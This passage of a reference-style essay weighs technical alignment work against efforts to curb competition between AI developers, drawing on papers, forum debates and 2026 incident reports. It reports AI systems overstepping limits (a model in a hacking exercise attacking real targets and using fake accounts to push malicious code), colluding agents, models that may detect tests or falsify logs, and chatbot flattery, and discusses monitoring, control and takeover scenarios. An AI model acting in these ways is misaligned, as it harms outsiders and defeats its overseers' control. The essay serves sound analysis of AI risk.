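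The hardest claim to believe is that a collapse would be permanent. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. This is evidence that shocks travel fast, but most economies recovered from the pandemic. She also acknowledges that researchers have not yet developed and validated models of how the feedback loops would interact.

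The scenario also supports upstream work less than it may seem to. If manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, unemployment and lost rights together weaken society, then reducing any one of them helps, and model-level fixes could reduce some of them. Favouring upstream work would require showing that these harms share a cause, and Kasirzadeh does not trace them all to competition.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both accounts include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out organised opposition. People who feel threatened by a technology tend to mobilise against it, which can stall or reverse trends. He borrows an image from Roland's *War and Technology*, in which an invention opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. The objection is slightly unfair to Kasirzadeh, whose diagram of rising risk includes partial recoveries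 and who mentions counteracting feedback that can contain a crisis up to some threshold. Kulveit and colleagues argue that competitors displace those who resist, which answers the objection well for a single cautious firm but less well for a movement large enough to change the law for every firm at once.

If the objection is right, permanent disempowerment is less likely. But the objection is a weak argument against upstream work, because a movement that changes the law is successful upstream work. Jedlička also doesn't expect opposition to make the transition safe. He thinks the expectation of very advanced AI could provoke serious social conflict before any such system exists.

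### Aligned agents in harmful groups

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) challenges model-level work more directly. It argues that human values are too varied and changeable to give alignment a single target, that nobody can guarantee a system will meet a given target in every situation, and that aligned systems could still do serious harm. The last claim matters most here because it would hold even if technical researchers succeeded completely.

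Some of Großmann's evidence comes from experiments with groups of AI agents. Shen and colleagues built single agents and teams of agents from models that had learned to follow the written principles Anthropic uses for Claude. The teams met business goals better than the single agents did, but their solutions scored worse on ethical criteria. Nakamura and colleagues gave a group of agents a shared goal and let them communicate privately. Some agents came to pursue conflicting goals without being told to collude, and the group performed worse. In simulations by De Marzo and colleagues, pressure to conform could push a whole population of agents from their default opinion to the opposite one.

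Großmann concedes that none of these studies established that the agents were perfectly aligned to begin with, so the results could also mean that each agent had small flaws that mattered more in a group. They show that good behaviour in single agents sometimes fails to carry over to groups, which is a weaker claim than the paper's "Alignment does not compose". A developer could also respond by training and testing whole teams of agents, which would be a model-level fix. Großmann may be right to expect the problem to reappear when those teams meet people, institutions and changing incentives, but the experiments don't test this.

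His examples of harm from permitted help are more persuasive, because they don't depend on a claim about perfect alignment. A small group of hackers might give up on a target that runs unfamiliar software. An AI system could make the attack feasible by explaining the software, interpreting its logs and adapting some code, each of which is acceptable help on its own. AI can also make public comments and legal filings so easy to submit that agencies cannot cope with the volume.

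The paper's claim that nobody can guarantee alignment gives much less support to upstream work. The claim relies partly on proofs that no general procedure can verify a sufficiently complex system in every case. Liability laws and treaties don't come with that kind of guarantee either, so the proofs are a poor reason to move money from work on models to work on institutions.

### Competition and the five conditions

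No published analysis appears to have checked whether competition between AI developers meets the conditions for a fundamental cause. The closest is *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026), a preliminary working paper that instead applies five conditions from game theory. It describes a trap in which many independent actors each gain by pressing ahead whatever the others do, although all would be better off if all held back. Pressing ahead also harms others, and restraint is hard to enforce. Dasdan argues that AI development is such a trap if the payoffs have this form. That would explain why the competition continues, but not why harm should return after a fix, which is the distinctive claim of fundamental cause theory.

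The assessment below is therefore this reference's own. It uses Freese and Lutfey's conditions for any cause X and outcome Y. Here X is pressure to release capable systems before rivals do, and Y is serious harm from AI.

Competition between AI developers plausibly makes their systems less safe, but this is unproven. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' views, defines competitive dynamics as a race "increasing the risk they release unsafe and error-prone systems". This definition assumes that competition reduces safety, so it isn't evidence for that claim. Competition and danger could also rise together without rivalry making anyone careless, because more capable AI attracts more competitors and is more dangerous in itself. Formal models of races show how competition could reduce safety, but not whether it does in practice.

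There are probably many paths from pressure to release early to serious harm. The pressure could lead a developer to shorten testing, hire fewer safety staff, give AI agents more freedom or lobby for weaker rules. Harm could then come from accidents, misuse or a gradual loss of control. People expect most of these paths but haven't measured them.

*Does one path dominate?* People who disagree about the safety portfolio often do so because they answer this question differently. Someone who thinks the main danger is a misaligned system seizing control may see one dominant path, in which pressure leads developers to neglect alignment, causing disaster. Freese and Lutfey's reasoning about stress implies that this person should concentrate on alignment. Someone who expects the slow harms that Kasirzadeh describes will see no dominant path. The answer also depends on wording, because a vague label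 such as "haste" can make any collection of paths count as one. This condition is doubtful until there is better evidence about which catastrophe is most likely.

*Do the paths mostly point one way?* The theory allows for weaker effects in the opposite direction. For example, Freese and Lutfey mention that some better-off diabetes patients let their blood sugar run high to stay thin. Competition also has some effects that favour safety, since customers may abandon an unreliable product, and Critch notes that companies in some industries have raced to raise standards. These effects should be strongest for faults that customers notice, such as a coding assistant deleting files. Customers probably won't notice a slightly higher chance of a disaster that would mostly harm other people. So the paths may well point mostly one way for rare harms to outsiders, but this is doubtful for everyday faults.

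Selection is one candidate for a metamechanism. If developers who release early win more customers, investors and staff, time-saving practices will spread. When a regulator bans one shortcut, developers who have found another will pull ahead, even if nobody intends this. But selection works best on many competitors over many rounds, as in the Production Web. Only a few companies build the most capable models, so chance and the judgement of a few executives could easily matter more.

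The other candidate is deliberate choice. A manager with a deadline who cannot take one shortcut looks for the easiest one still permitted. This resembles Link and Phelan's explanation of health inequality, in which people use whatever resources they have to protect themselves, and it could operate with only two companies. The substitution stops when the remaining shortcuts are no longer worthwhile. Suppose three shortcuts would save ten, six and one weeks, and a manager would accept a two-week delay to avoid the trouble that any of them might cause. Once regulators close the first two, the manager will leave the third alone. However, new capabilities keep creating shortcuts, and Link and Phelan thought a fundamental cause needs roughly this kind of changing world.

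Both candidates should bring harm back mainly after fixes that carry a high safety tax, because competition rewards danger only when danger saves time or money. If a fix costs a developer almost nothing, selection has nothing to act on and the manager has no reason to look for a way round it. The main exception is risk compensation, which means taking more risk because a safety measure has made an activity less dangerous. For instance, a developer might respond to a cheap and effective monitor by giving its AI agents access to more sensitive systems. On present evidence, there is a plausible metamechanism for costly fixes and a much weaker one for cheap fixes.

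Competition therefore probably meets one of the five conditions, that there are many paths. It may also meet the other four, but each is doubtful for at least some kinds of harm, so there isn't enough support for calling competition a fundamental cause of harm from AI in general.

### From a gap to a total

Even if competition met all five conditions, the theory, taken literally, would predict only a lasting gap in safety between developers under heavy pressure and developers under light pressure. The policy conclusion usually drawn from it is also about gaps. *Keeping People Down, In (Line) and Out*, an interview study about people who miss out on health care, takes the theory to suggest that policies aimed at intervening mechanisms are insufficient to address health inequalities. This is no reason to think such policies are insufficient to reduce the total risk from AI.

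A gap in adoption can still affect the total risk, because one careless developer could harm everyone. Suppose ten developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster, so the overall chance is about 9.6%. Nine of them adopt a fix that cuts their own risk to 0.1%, but the tenth, under more pressure, does not. The overall chance falls substantially, to about 1.9%, but the tenth developer now accounts for more than half of what remains. Further improvements by the other nine would achieve little, so it makes sense to ask why the tenth refused the fix.

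The share of a risk that returns by another route after a fix also varies. If a fix removes four percentage points of risk and new shortcuts restore three, the fix has still prevented one. Upstream work with the same resources would have to prevent more than one point to be the better choice, and it could fail too. The fix is worthless only if all four points return. Fundamental cause theory doesn't include an estimate of how much will return, so any estimate has to come from cases in which people fixed something and then watched what happened.

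## The case for working on the models

The simplest reason for working on the models is that even a developer with no competitors and unlimited time would have to know how to make a powerful AI system do what people intend. A company under less competitive pressure may be more willing to use a safe method, but somebody has to invent the method first.

Events in 2026 suggest that the existing methods fall short. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual safeguards against hacking. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, affecting real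 people and organisations. It used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this and some similar incidents partly to poor operational security. It also blames two faults in the company's models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had already described both faults in documents about earlier models and presumably wanted to remove them, but had not managed to do so.

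Competition may be part of the reason. Benton (2026) wrote in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that competition pushes every leading AI company "to underinvest in safety". With more time and money, Anthropic might have found a remedy. A government could also ban developers from building a dangerous system, which would protect people even if nobody knew how to align it. But unless the ban was permanent, someone would have to work out how to align the system before the ban ended.

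### Would an aligned firm turn on its shareholders?

The most detailed debate about whether a technical solution would be enough took place in 2021, in the comments under Critch's post about the Production Web, his story of automated firms that compete until people die out. Paul Christiano agreed that a firm run by aligned AI would automate completely, trade with other automated firms and produce as efficiently as it could, but he couldn't see when it would start using its resources against its own shareholders. If food and oxygen were running short, an aligned chief executive would presumably work as hard to secure them as it had to build factories, and it could explain the danger to its board.

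Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree. In his version, the automated chief executive at first meets the board regularly so that the directors can correct it. The meetings slow the company down, so the directors tell the chief executive to act without consulting them. It warns that its decisions will match their wishes less closely, and they tell it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but the boards fail to agree, and each company drifts further from what its owners want.

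Christiano considered that system misaligned in the ordinary sense. He called keeping people happy with each decision while moving away from what they really want "a paradigm example of being misaligned", and he would expect it if researchers made no progress on alignment. He also thought competition was too weak to force the drift. He estimated that if people save 99% of their income on average, someone who saves only 95% would lose about half their share of the world's wealth while the economy grew 10,000-fold. The loss may be even smaller. If fortunes grow at rates proportional to saving, that person's wealth grows about 6,900-fold (10,000^(95/99)), so their share falls by less than a third. A firm that spent a few per cent of its income on protecting people would lose ground just as slowly.

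Critch doubted that the disadvantage would be so small in the early years. He imagined a faster, less scrupulous group gaining influence within one country and a rival country copying it to keep up, with each step too small to alarm regulators. Another commenter suggested that the disagreement depended on how hard it is to keep such a system in line. If a small team can do it in a couple of days, the system is only slightly misaligned and the main problem is the pressure to skip the check. If it takes a large part of the human effort that went into training the system, the technical problem was never solved.

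Carl Shulman, who also studies the risks of advanced AI, sided with Christiano. He argued that honest AI advisers would warn leaders that uncontrolled competition was about to kill everyone, and that the great powers would then step in, since they already regulate companies for far less serious reasons. Shulman thought that reasonably effective alignment would eliminate "a supermajority of the risk". Critch still put the chance of a race to the bottom ending in human extinction this century at 10% or more, and the chance of a takeover by a single system at no more than about 3%.

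Christiano was right about the original story. But the directors in Critch's reply knowingly accept a misaligned system because their competitors do, and Shulman himself called competitive pressure the main reason anyone would give badly aligned systems enough freedom to cause a catastrophe. Rohin Shah, commenting on Critch's story and a similar one by Christiano, thought each needed both a coordination failure and an alignment failure, and would be implausible if either failure were much less severe.

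Shah's best guess was that an additional technical researcher would do more good by working on intent alignment (getting a system to try to do what its user wants) than by working on coordination. He didn't hold this view very firmly, and thought it mattered less than which topic the researcher found more interesting. His guess covers only technical research, so it is little help in deciding how much money should go to lawyers or economists instead.

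### Solutions that other developers can copy

Once someone publishes the solution to a technical problem, every developer can use it, whereas a law has to pass in one country after another. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a version of this argument, which he calls the "race to the top". *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints his October 2026 reply to a critic, Nathan Calvin. Amodei wrote that "we can raise the bar for the entire industry" by showing how to build AI responsibly, and that this works far better if the company doing it is among the leaders.

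People make a similar argument about climate change. *The Hidden Risks of Energy Innovation*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, describes the reasoning that if clean technology becomes cheaper than dirty fuel, all countries will want it and will have no burden to fight over. That argument depends on the price, though. Amodei listed Anthropic's strong safeguards against biological weapons among the measures that had cost it a good deal commercially, and a competitor may decline to copy such a measure. Staying among the leaders also means competing with them. Calvin complained that Anthropic had dropped its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

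If every developer copies one method, they also copy any flaw in it. Suppose any given method has a 5% chance of a hidden flaw. If ten developers each invent their own method, and the flaws are independent, the chance that at least one system fails is about 40%. If they all use the same method, the chance is 5%, but all ten would fail together. Copying is much safer if a single failure would be catastrophic. It is less attractive if the world could recover from one failure but not from ten at once.

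### Fewer people to persuade

The physicist Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, wrote the classic defence of technical solutions to social problems. He used the term "technological fix" for a technology that either removes a social problem without changing people's attitudes or makes it easier to solve. In *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?*, Weinberg (1966) argued that solving a social problem means persuading many people to behave differently, whereas a technical project needs far fewer decisions. He gave the example of the Manhattan Project, which was comparatively simple to organise once President Roosevelt had decided to pursue atomic energy. He also pointed out that a woman has to accept an intrauterine device only once, while taking the pill requires her to stay motivated every day.

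Similarly, an AI company can retrain a model without the consent of its competitors or any government, so it can act faster than most treaties can be negotiated. Anthropic announced changes to its practices on August 31, 2026, within about a month of reporting the first of that summer's incidents.

Weinberg acknowledged, however, that applying a fix also takes social action. Researchers may not need anyone's permission to invent a safer training method, but each developer has to decide to use it. Only a few companies build the most capable models, so a researcher has few people to persuade. This advantage over upstream work is smaller than in Weinberg's examples, though, because a regulator also has few companies to supervise.

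### Buying time

Critics told Weinberg that technological fixes were temporary and created new problems as they solved old ones. He agreed, and wrote that "technology will never replace social engineering". He valued fixes largely because they "buy time" for slower social change. His most provocative example was the hydrogen bomb, which he thought had made large-scale war too frightening to start. He called the resulting peace fragile but much better than a nuclear war.

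A model-level fix that fails after a few years could likewise be worth having if most of the danger falls within those years. One reason to expect the danger to pass is that trustworthy AI systems could take over some of the safety research. Shulman, for instance, thought that once aligned systems were clever enough, they could work out how groups of AI agents should cooperate. He expected the more important coordination problems to arise earlier, among the people developing AI, when such help might not yet be available.

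Nobody knows how long the dangerous period will last. If models keep becoming more capable, a fix also has to work on systems very different from those its inventors tested. Weinberg's own forecasts are a reason for caution, since he had "little doubt" that huge nuclear plants for desalting seawater would appear on many dry coasts within ten to twenty years, and they did not. Even a fix that works as hoped only postpones the harm if nobody uses the extra time.

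### Three rules for technological fixes

Weinberg didn't offer a test for telling promising fixes from unpromising ones. Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson proposed one in *Nature* in 2008. They compared vaccination, which has made great progress against disease, with the teaching of reading, where a century of research has produced no method that clearly works better than the rest. Arizona State University's *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* summarises their three rules:

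- The technology should contain most of what connects the problem to its solution. A vaccine works even in a badly run health system because it deals with nearly everything that matters for preventing the disease.
- People should be able to judge the results by fairly clear and uncontroversial criteria.
- Research should improve a standardised technical core that already exists, as vaccine research does.

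Alignment training is a useful test case. In a common form, people compare a model's answers and choose the better ones. Engineers train a second model to predict those choices, then adjust the first to produce answers that the second scores highly. The method easily meets the rule about a technical core, since developers share the basic procedure and can improve it step by step.

Training that rewards answers evaluators approve of only partly passes the rule about cause and effect. It works well when evaluators can recognise a good answer, but when they can't, a model may learn to produce work that merely looks good. Unlike a vaccine, the training also doesn't protect people regardless of circumstances, because a developer can still give a badly tested model access to sensitive systems.

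Only some results can be judged by clear criteria. Testers can find out whether a model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent by asking it thousands of times and counting the refusals. It is much harder to find out how a model would behave if it believed nobody was checking. After the hacking exercise, AISI and Anthropic agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, but XenoSpectrum reports that they disagreed about why newer models did better. The newer models might have been better trained, or they might have noticed that they were being tested. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, had raised a similar worry in March 2026 in its review of Anthropic's report on possible sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Weinberg's engineers could judge their results more easily, since a hydrogen bomb "either goes off or it doesn't", as Weinberg (1966) observed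 in *Will Technology Replace Social Engineering?*, a longer version of his essay.

*A formal discussion of the Sarewitz-Nelson rules*, by Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz, turns the rules into a scoring method. Experts score a technology between 0 and 1 on each rule, and a function combines the three scores. A zero on any rule makes the total zero, and if one score is perfect, the total depends only on the other two. Multiplying the scores is one simple way to meet these conditions. With invented scores of 0.9 for its technical core, 0.4 for cause and effect and 0.3 for clear criteria, alignment training would get 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.3, or about 0.11. Perfecting the core would raise the total only to 0.12, but doubling the score for clear criteria would double the total. On these numbers, better tests for hidden misalignment would help more than further refining the training procedure.

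A technology with a low score can still succeed. Almudi and colleagues point out that Alessandro Volta invented the electric battery without an established theory or standard technique to build on, so his work would have scored near zero by this method. They recommend using the rules to screen out unpromising fixes.

A low score also doesn't show that social reform would do better. Sarewitz and Nelson thought outcomes are much harder to improve when people have to apply knowledge through incentives, organisations or public policy. Attempts to reduce competition between AI developers have no standardised core, and experts would argue about how to measure their success. By these rules, alignment training looks less promising than a vaccine but probably more promising than most upstream work.

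### Why present risk is low

The most serious challenge to the case for model-level work concerns what that work has achieved so far. In August 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in its models as low, up from very low in February. Its *Risk Report* (2026) supports this rating by arguing that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that severe and pervasive hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from milder misalignment.

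Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), examined this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

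The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it is better evidence about the company's argument than about its models. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but Jurkovic and colleagues say that the company removed nothing and that their conclusions did not change.

Limited capabilities may not keep the risk low for long. In June METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and judged that it probably could not fully and reliably automate leading research projects that last several weeks. But the tasks were too easy to establish an upper limit on what the model could do. By November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, though it agreed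 that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. By then Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026).

If METR is right, developers have less of a solution to copy than talk of a race to the top implies, and risk has stayed low so far more because models are weak than because of any fix. Safeguards may still prevent plenty of ordinary misuse, even if nobody can show that they would stop a catastrophe. The finding also makes the first argument for technical work more urgent, because more capable models will need methods that developers do not yet have. Upstream work doesn't explain the low risk either, because regulation and restraint among competitors probably did little to limit what these models could do.

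## The case for technical work that changes incentives

Technical work sometimes addresses upstream causes by reducing what competitors lose by being careful. If a safeguard takes almost no time or money to add to a model, a hurried developer has less reason to leave it out. A device wired into data centres that shows one country how another is using its chips makes it less risky for both to slow down. Technical work can also supply measurements that laws, insurers and courts need.

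### Making the safe choice cheaper

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers who split their computing power between performance and safety. Higher performance improves a developer's chance of winning the race. The odds that a developer avoids causing a disaster are s = A·X^α·p^(−θ), where X is the computing power it uses for safety, p is its system's performance, A and α describe how productive that computing power is, and θ is the safety tax. If θ is 1, doubling performance halves those odds unless the developer uses more computing power for safety. If θ is zero, raising performance doesn't reduce safety. θ can even be negative, for example in a market where buyers reject anything unsafe, as they might with self-driving cars.

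Technical research can lower θ, and that affects which upstream policies work. Suppose performance grows with the square root of the computing power used for it, and α is also one half. If θ is 2, a developer that doubles its spending on both safety and performance multiplies its odds of avoiding disaster by about 0.7. If θ is 0.5, it multiplies them by about 1.2. A government that made computing power more expensive would improve safety in the first case and reduce it in the second. Under these assumptions, Jensen and colleagues put the dividing line for identical developers at θ = 1. So anyone proposing to tax chips needs to know how large the safety tax is, which is partly a technical question.

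*Alignment Pretraining* (January 2026) describes a method that might have a low alignment tax. Developers usually teach a model good behaviour after it has learned from an enormous body of text. This method instead adds artificially written text to that earlier stage, on the theory that a model's behaviour partly reflects what it has read about AI. It needs no new algorithms, works alongside the usual later training, and seems to have only a marginal effect on general capabilities. The paper predicts that developers will prefer techniques that are easy to add and barely weaken a model. That is plausible, but these advantages don't show that the method would work on much more capable systems.

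Demand for safety also depends on who the customer is. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, expects governments and businesses to be more risk-averse than consumers, who often can't judge how safe a product is. When a company uses a model internally, there is no outside customer to demand safety.

In a talk called *Sociotechnical AI safety*, David Krueger objected to the term "alignment tax" because it suggests that a developer can pay the tax and then own an aligned system. Much of the burden he had in mind comes from finding out whether a system is safe. An organisation may need weeks to discuss a result that an AI system could act on in milliseconds. Krueger expects the burden of keeping people involved to become enormous, and better training methods won't remove it.

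Making safety techniques less burdensome also helps only if developers respond to the change. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* distinguishes developers by their motives. A developer that worries about the same risks as safety researchers, but is in a hurry, will choose whatever reduces risk most for a given burden, so a less burdensome technique helps it directly. A developer that mainly wants to satisfy regulators or angry employees will choose whatever satisfies them, and may ignore a technique that works and adds little burden. The essay predicts that both situations will occur as dangerous AI develops.

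### Safeguards that fail together

Developers often combine several safeguards so that one can catch what another misses. Suppose three safeguards each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail together 0.1% of the time. Now suppose a shared cause, present 5% of the time, defeats all three. Each safeguard may still fail 10% of the time overall, but all three now fail together about 5% of the time, or fifty times as often. A fourth safeguard with the same weakness would barely help, while halving the frequency of the shared cause would roughly halve the risk that all the safeguards fail together.

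In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, first posted in October 2025, Dung and Mai (2026) looked for shared causes of this kind. They judged seven alignment methods against seven conditions that could make them fail. One is that developers are unwilling or unable to bear the safety tax. Others include sudden jumps in capability, models that pretend to be aligned, and AI systems that collude.

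| Method | How it works | Does unwillingness to pay defeat it? | How many of the other six conditions do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate a model's answers | No | 5 |
| AI feedback | An AI system rates answers by written rules | No | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | No | 6 |
| Debate | Two AI systems argue and a person picks the winner | Unclear | 5 |
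| Representation engineering | Engineers adjust how a model internally represents ideas such as honesty | No | 2 |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker AI systems, then trains them on the results | Yes | 1 |
| Scientist AI | A system explains and predicts but pursues no goals | Yes | 0, with 2 unclear |

A developer under pressure keeps the cheap methods and drops the expensive ones. Unlike the shared cause in the example, unwillingness to pay doesn't defeat every method at once, but most of the methods that remain have nearly the same weaknesses. Dung and Mai doubt that private companies would pay for Scientist AI or iterated amplification, and suggest that publicly funded projects might. They also call for political action to make developers more willing to pay. Technical work could help by making the expensive methods cheaper.

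These are the judgements of two researchers, who call their analysis exploratory and measured no failure rates. They also list iterated amplification in their table as not susceptible to deception or collusion, although they suggest in the text that the AI systems it uses may be prone to both. Representation engineering is an exception to the pattern, since it needs few resources and has few of the listed weaknesses.

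### Letting rivals check each other

A government might be willing to slow AI development if its rival did the same, but refuse because it couldn't tell whether the rival was cheating. Engineers can work on that problem without changing any model.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes placing devices called network taps on every wire that carries information between a data centre and the outside world. The taps compute a hash of the traffic, a short string that serves as a fingerprint. Anyone with the original data can check it against the hash, but nobody can recover the data from the hash alone. An auditor can later demand the data behind particular hashes, and the operator must send that data to a checking facility designed to protect the operator's secrets. If the operator has altered the data, the hashes won't match.

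*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) describes a larger system built around such taps, intended for rival states and existing data centres. Inspectors would pick records at random and have several different machines repeat the computations. They could then check, for instance, whether a data centre was running approved models or secretly training new ones.

Random checks keep the work manageable. Suppose an operator falsifies 1% of its records and inspectors test 300 records chosen at random. The chance that they miss every false record is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, however many records there are.

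Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that taps at the edge of a data centre would cost less than 0.01% of the data centre's price. Monitoring the much heavier traffic inside it would be harder. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that states could probably verify many kinds of agreement without speculative technology, though verifying some would require major investment.

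Taps cannot reveal an undeclared data centre, and Cankaya and colleagues leave that problem to others. They also leave regulators to decide which computations to allow. The engineering is also at an early stage. According to *Fides*, an open-source project that tests part of the approach, the hardware firm developing prototypes has rated most of the necessary work as not started or not on track. Even a perfect tap would be useless to governments that didn't want an agreement.

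### Measurements that rules can use

Laws, insurance contracts and court judgments about dangerous AI all depend on someone being able to measure the danger. For example, when METR tested Anthropic's models in 2026, it thought the July models had plausibly crossed a warning threshold for automated research. A law could attach duties to a threshold like this, an insurer could charge more above it, and a court could ask whether a developer had tested for it. But METR's June tasks were too easy to show the extent of Mythos 5's abilities, so a rule based on them could not have distinguished a model slightly above the threshold from one far above it.

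Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who is about to become a professor of public policy at Harvard, works on another kind of measurement. He told the podcaster Liron Shapira in June 2026 that he tests models by tampering with their internal workings to see whether they then behave harmfully. Such tests matter most for models that anyone can download and retrain. A regulator could use them to require that safeguards survive a given amount of tampering.

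Redwood Research's essay argues that a law is unlikely to simply cap the yearly risk of an AI takeover and let developers find the cheapest way to comply. Companies are expected to run yearly risks of perhaps 10% or 20%, which no regulator would knowingly accept, so an assessment that showed a company meeting the cap would almost certainly be wrong. Lawmakers are more likely to require particular precautions, chosen partly because outsiders can check them. The essay favours AI control, meaning safeguards designed to work even if a model is misaligned, because outsiders can test control more reliably than alignment.

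A rule's effect also depends on whom it covers. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) presents a model in which one company creates a general-purpose AI system and another adapts it for a particular use. Weak rules that apply only to the second company can make the product less safe than it would be with no rules. Suitable standards for both companies improve safety and performance because they commit each company to doing its part.

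### Limits at every level

Nancy Leveson, an MIT computer scientist, developed a theory of accidents that makes the division between technical and upstream work look somewhat artificial. She sees safety as a property of the whole system. Regulators set limits for companies, managers set them for engineers, and software sets them for machines. Each level needs information from the one below, and accidents happen when the limits are missing or fail. An essay named after her book, *Engineering a Safer World*, applies the theory to AI and concludes that no disaster has a single root cause.

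The Tempe crash fits this description well. Limits were missing or weak at every level, from Uber's software to Arizona's rules, and when a manager did warn superiors, Uber kept the cars on the road.

To keep a system within limits, people at each level must be able to see what is happening, understand it, decide what to do and act. AI differs from most hazards because it can interfere with the levels above it, for instance by deceiving its operators or helping someone lobby against a law. A developer sees what its AI agents are doing largely through logs, so an agent that falsified the logs could escape control. Tamper-proof logs are a technical product, but they protect managers' ability to oversee the agents.

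Leveson would rather have company managers take responsibility for safety than rely on governments, since official standards can take years to change. That advice is harder to follow when competitors gain from a manager's caution. Her theory is also more useful for finding gaps than for deciding how to divide a budget. After almost any accident, an investigator can find a failure at every level, and the theory doesn't provide a way to tell which would have been cheapest to prevent. According to a summary by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2026), Jeffrey Snover, who attended a workshop on Leveson's methods, drew the practical lesson that AI is a component, and that people should build safe systems instead of waiting for the component to become safe.

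### Casper's lasting institutional task

In a March 2025 essay, Casper went further and argued that AI safety is a never-ending struggle, fought mainly through institutions. He wrote that alignment would be enough only if no catastrophe came from the combined effects of many systems and the people controlling AI were reliably benevolent and responsible. He expects powerful AI to spread, as earlier technologies have, until some of its developers are reckless or malicious. His main comparison is with nuclear technology. Reactors and bombs mostly do what their users want, but nuclear war remains possible for institutional reasons. He therefore wants the field to prioritize capable government agencies, transparency and accountability, and disaster preparation.

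Casper offered Shapira evidence from 2025 and early 2026. ChatGPT flattered users so heavily that it sometimes coached them towards suicide, and the chatbot Grok praised Hitler and later let users make fake nude pictures of real people. He thinks that researchers had understood all of these problems by the end of 2023 and that the companies failed to apply what was known. He guesses that for every catastrophe that surprises careful people, 10 or 100 will come from carelessness or malice.

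Three incidents are a small and selective sample, and they involved fairly weak systems. The hacking exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked real targets is partly evidence against Casper's argument. Anthropic already knew about the faults it blamed for the incident, but understanding a problem is a long way from having a reliable remedy. Poor operational security also contributed, so the incident partly supports Casper's argument too.

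In a comment on Casper's essay, the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes objected that hardly anyone in the field thinks alignment is sufficient. He thought it was still necessary, because without it people would keep finding profitable ways to build powerful systems that didn't care whether humans lived. He drew a comparison with virology, complaining that a laboratory in Wuhan was studying potential pandemic viruses under weak precautions. He didn't think this made inventing the strictest precautions a waste. In his view, some people should make those precautions cheap and easy to use, while others press laboratories to adopt them.

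Casper replied that he was glad such precautions existed, but objected that leading companies and their allies gave alignment more attention than its usefulness justified. He also said that existing alignment methods were probably good enough. Much of the dispute depends on that claim. METR later doubted that anyone could rule out misalignment in Anthropic's models, which is a good reason to reject it.

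Another commenter questioned whether the task would last, arguing that systems much smarter than people would change institutions so thoroughly that today's coordination problems would be obsolete within a few decades. Casper thought ordinary institutions were unlikely to lose control in that way. If he is right, a competent regulator would be useful for generations. The commenter's view makes the next few decades far more important, along with technical work on the handover to smarter systems. Institutions that can act soon have a role under either view.

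### Whether safety research speeds up the race

Making AI safer can also make it easier to sell. Training on human feedback is the standard example. Paul Christiano and colleagues published an influential version in 2017, and OpenAI used the method to train ChatGPT in 2022. Dung and Mai explain that a model that has only learned to predict text behaves erratically and follows instructions poorly, and that human feedback makes it much more useful. It also discourages insults and other behaviour that companies want to avoid for their own reasons. Casper lists such methods among the field's investments that were doubtful for safety "at best". But companies already had good reason to make chatbots useful, so nobody knows how much safety research sped up the method's arrival.

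Krueger calls a related problem the "ditch of danger". Nobody wants to deploy a system so badly aligned that it is useless. As alignment improves, the system becomes profitable before it becomes trustworthy, and the developer has a strong incentive to release it at that stage.

Modeling Cooperation, a group that built an interactive version of a model by Robert Trager and colleagues, describes how a breakthrough could fail to make AI safer. Suppose a company accepts a 2% risk of disaster, and a new technique halves the risk at every level of performance. If the company changes nothing else, its risk falls to 1%. If it uses the technique to build a more powerful system with a 2% risk, it gains performance but is no safer than before. This is called risk compensation, and competition strengthens it because a company that keeps its risk at 1% may lose to one that builds the more powerful system.

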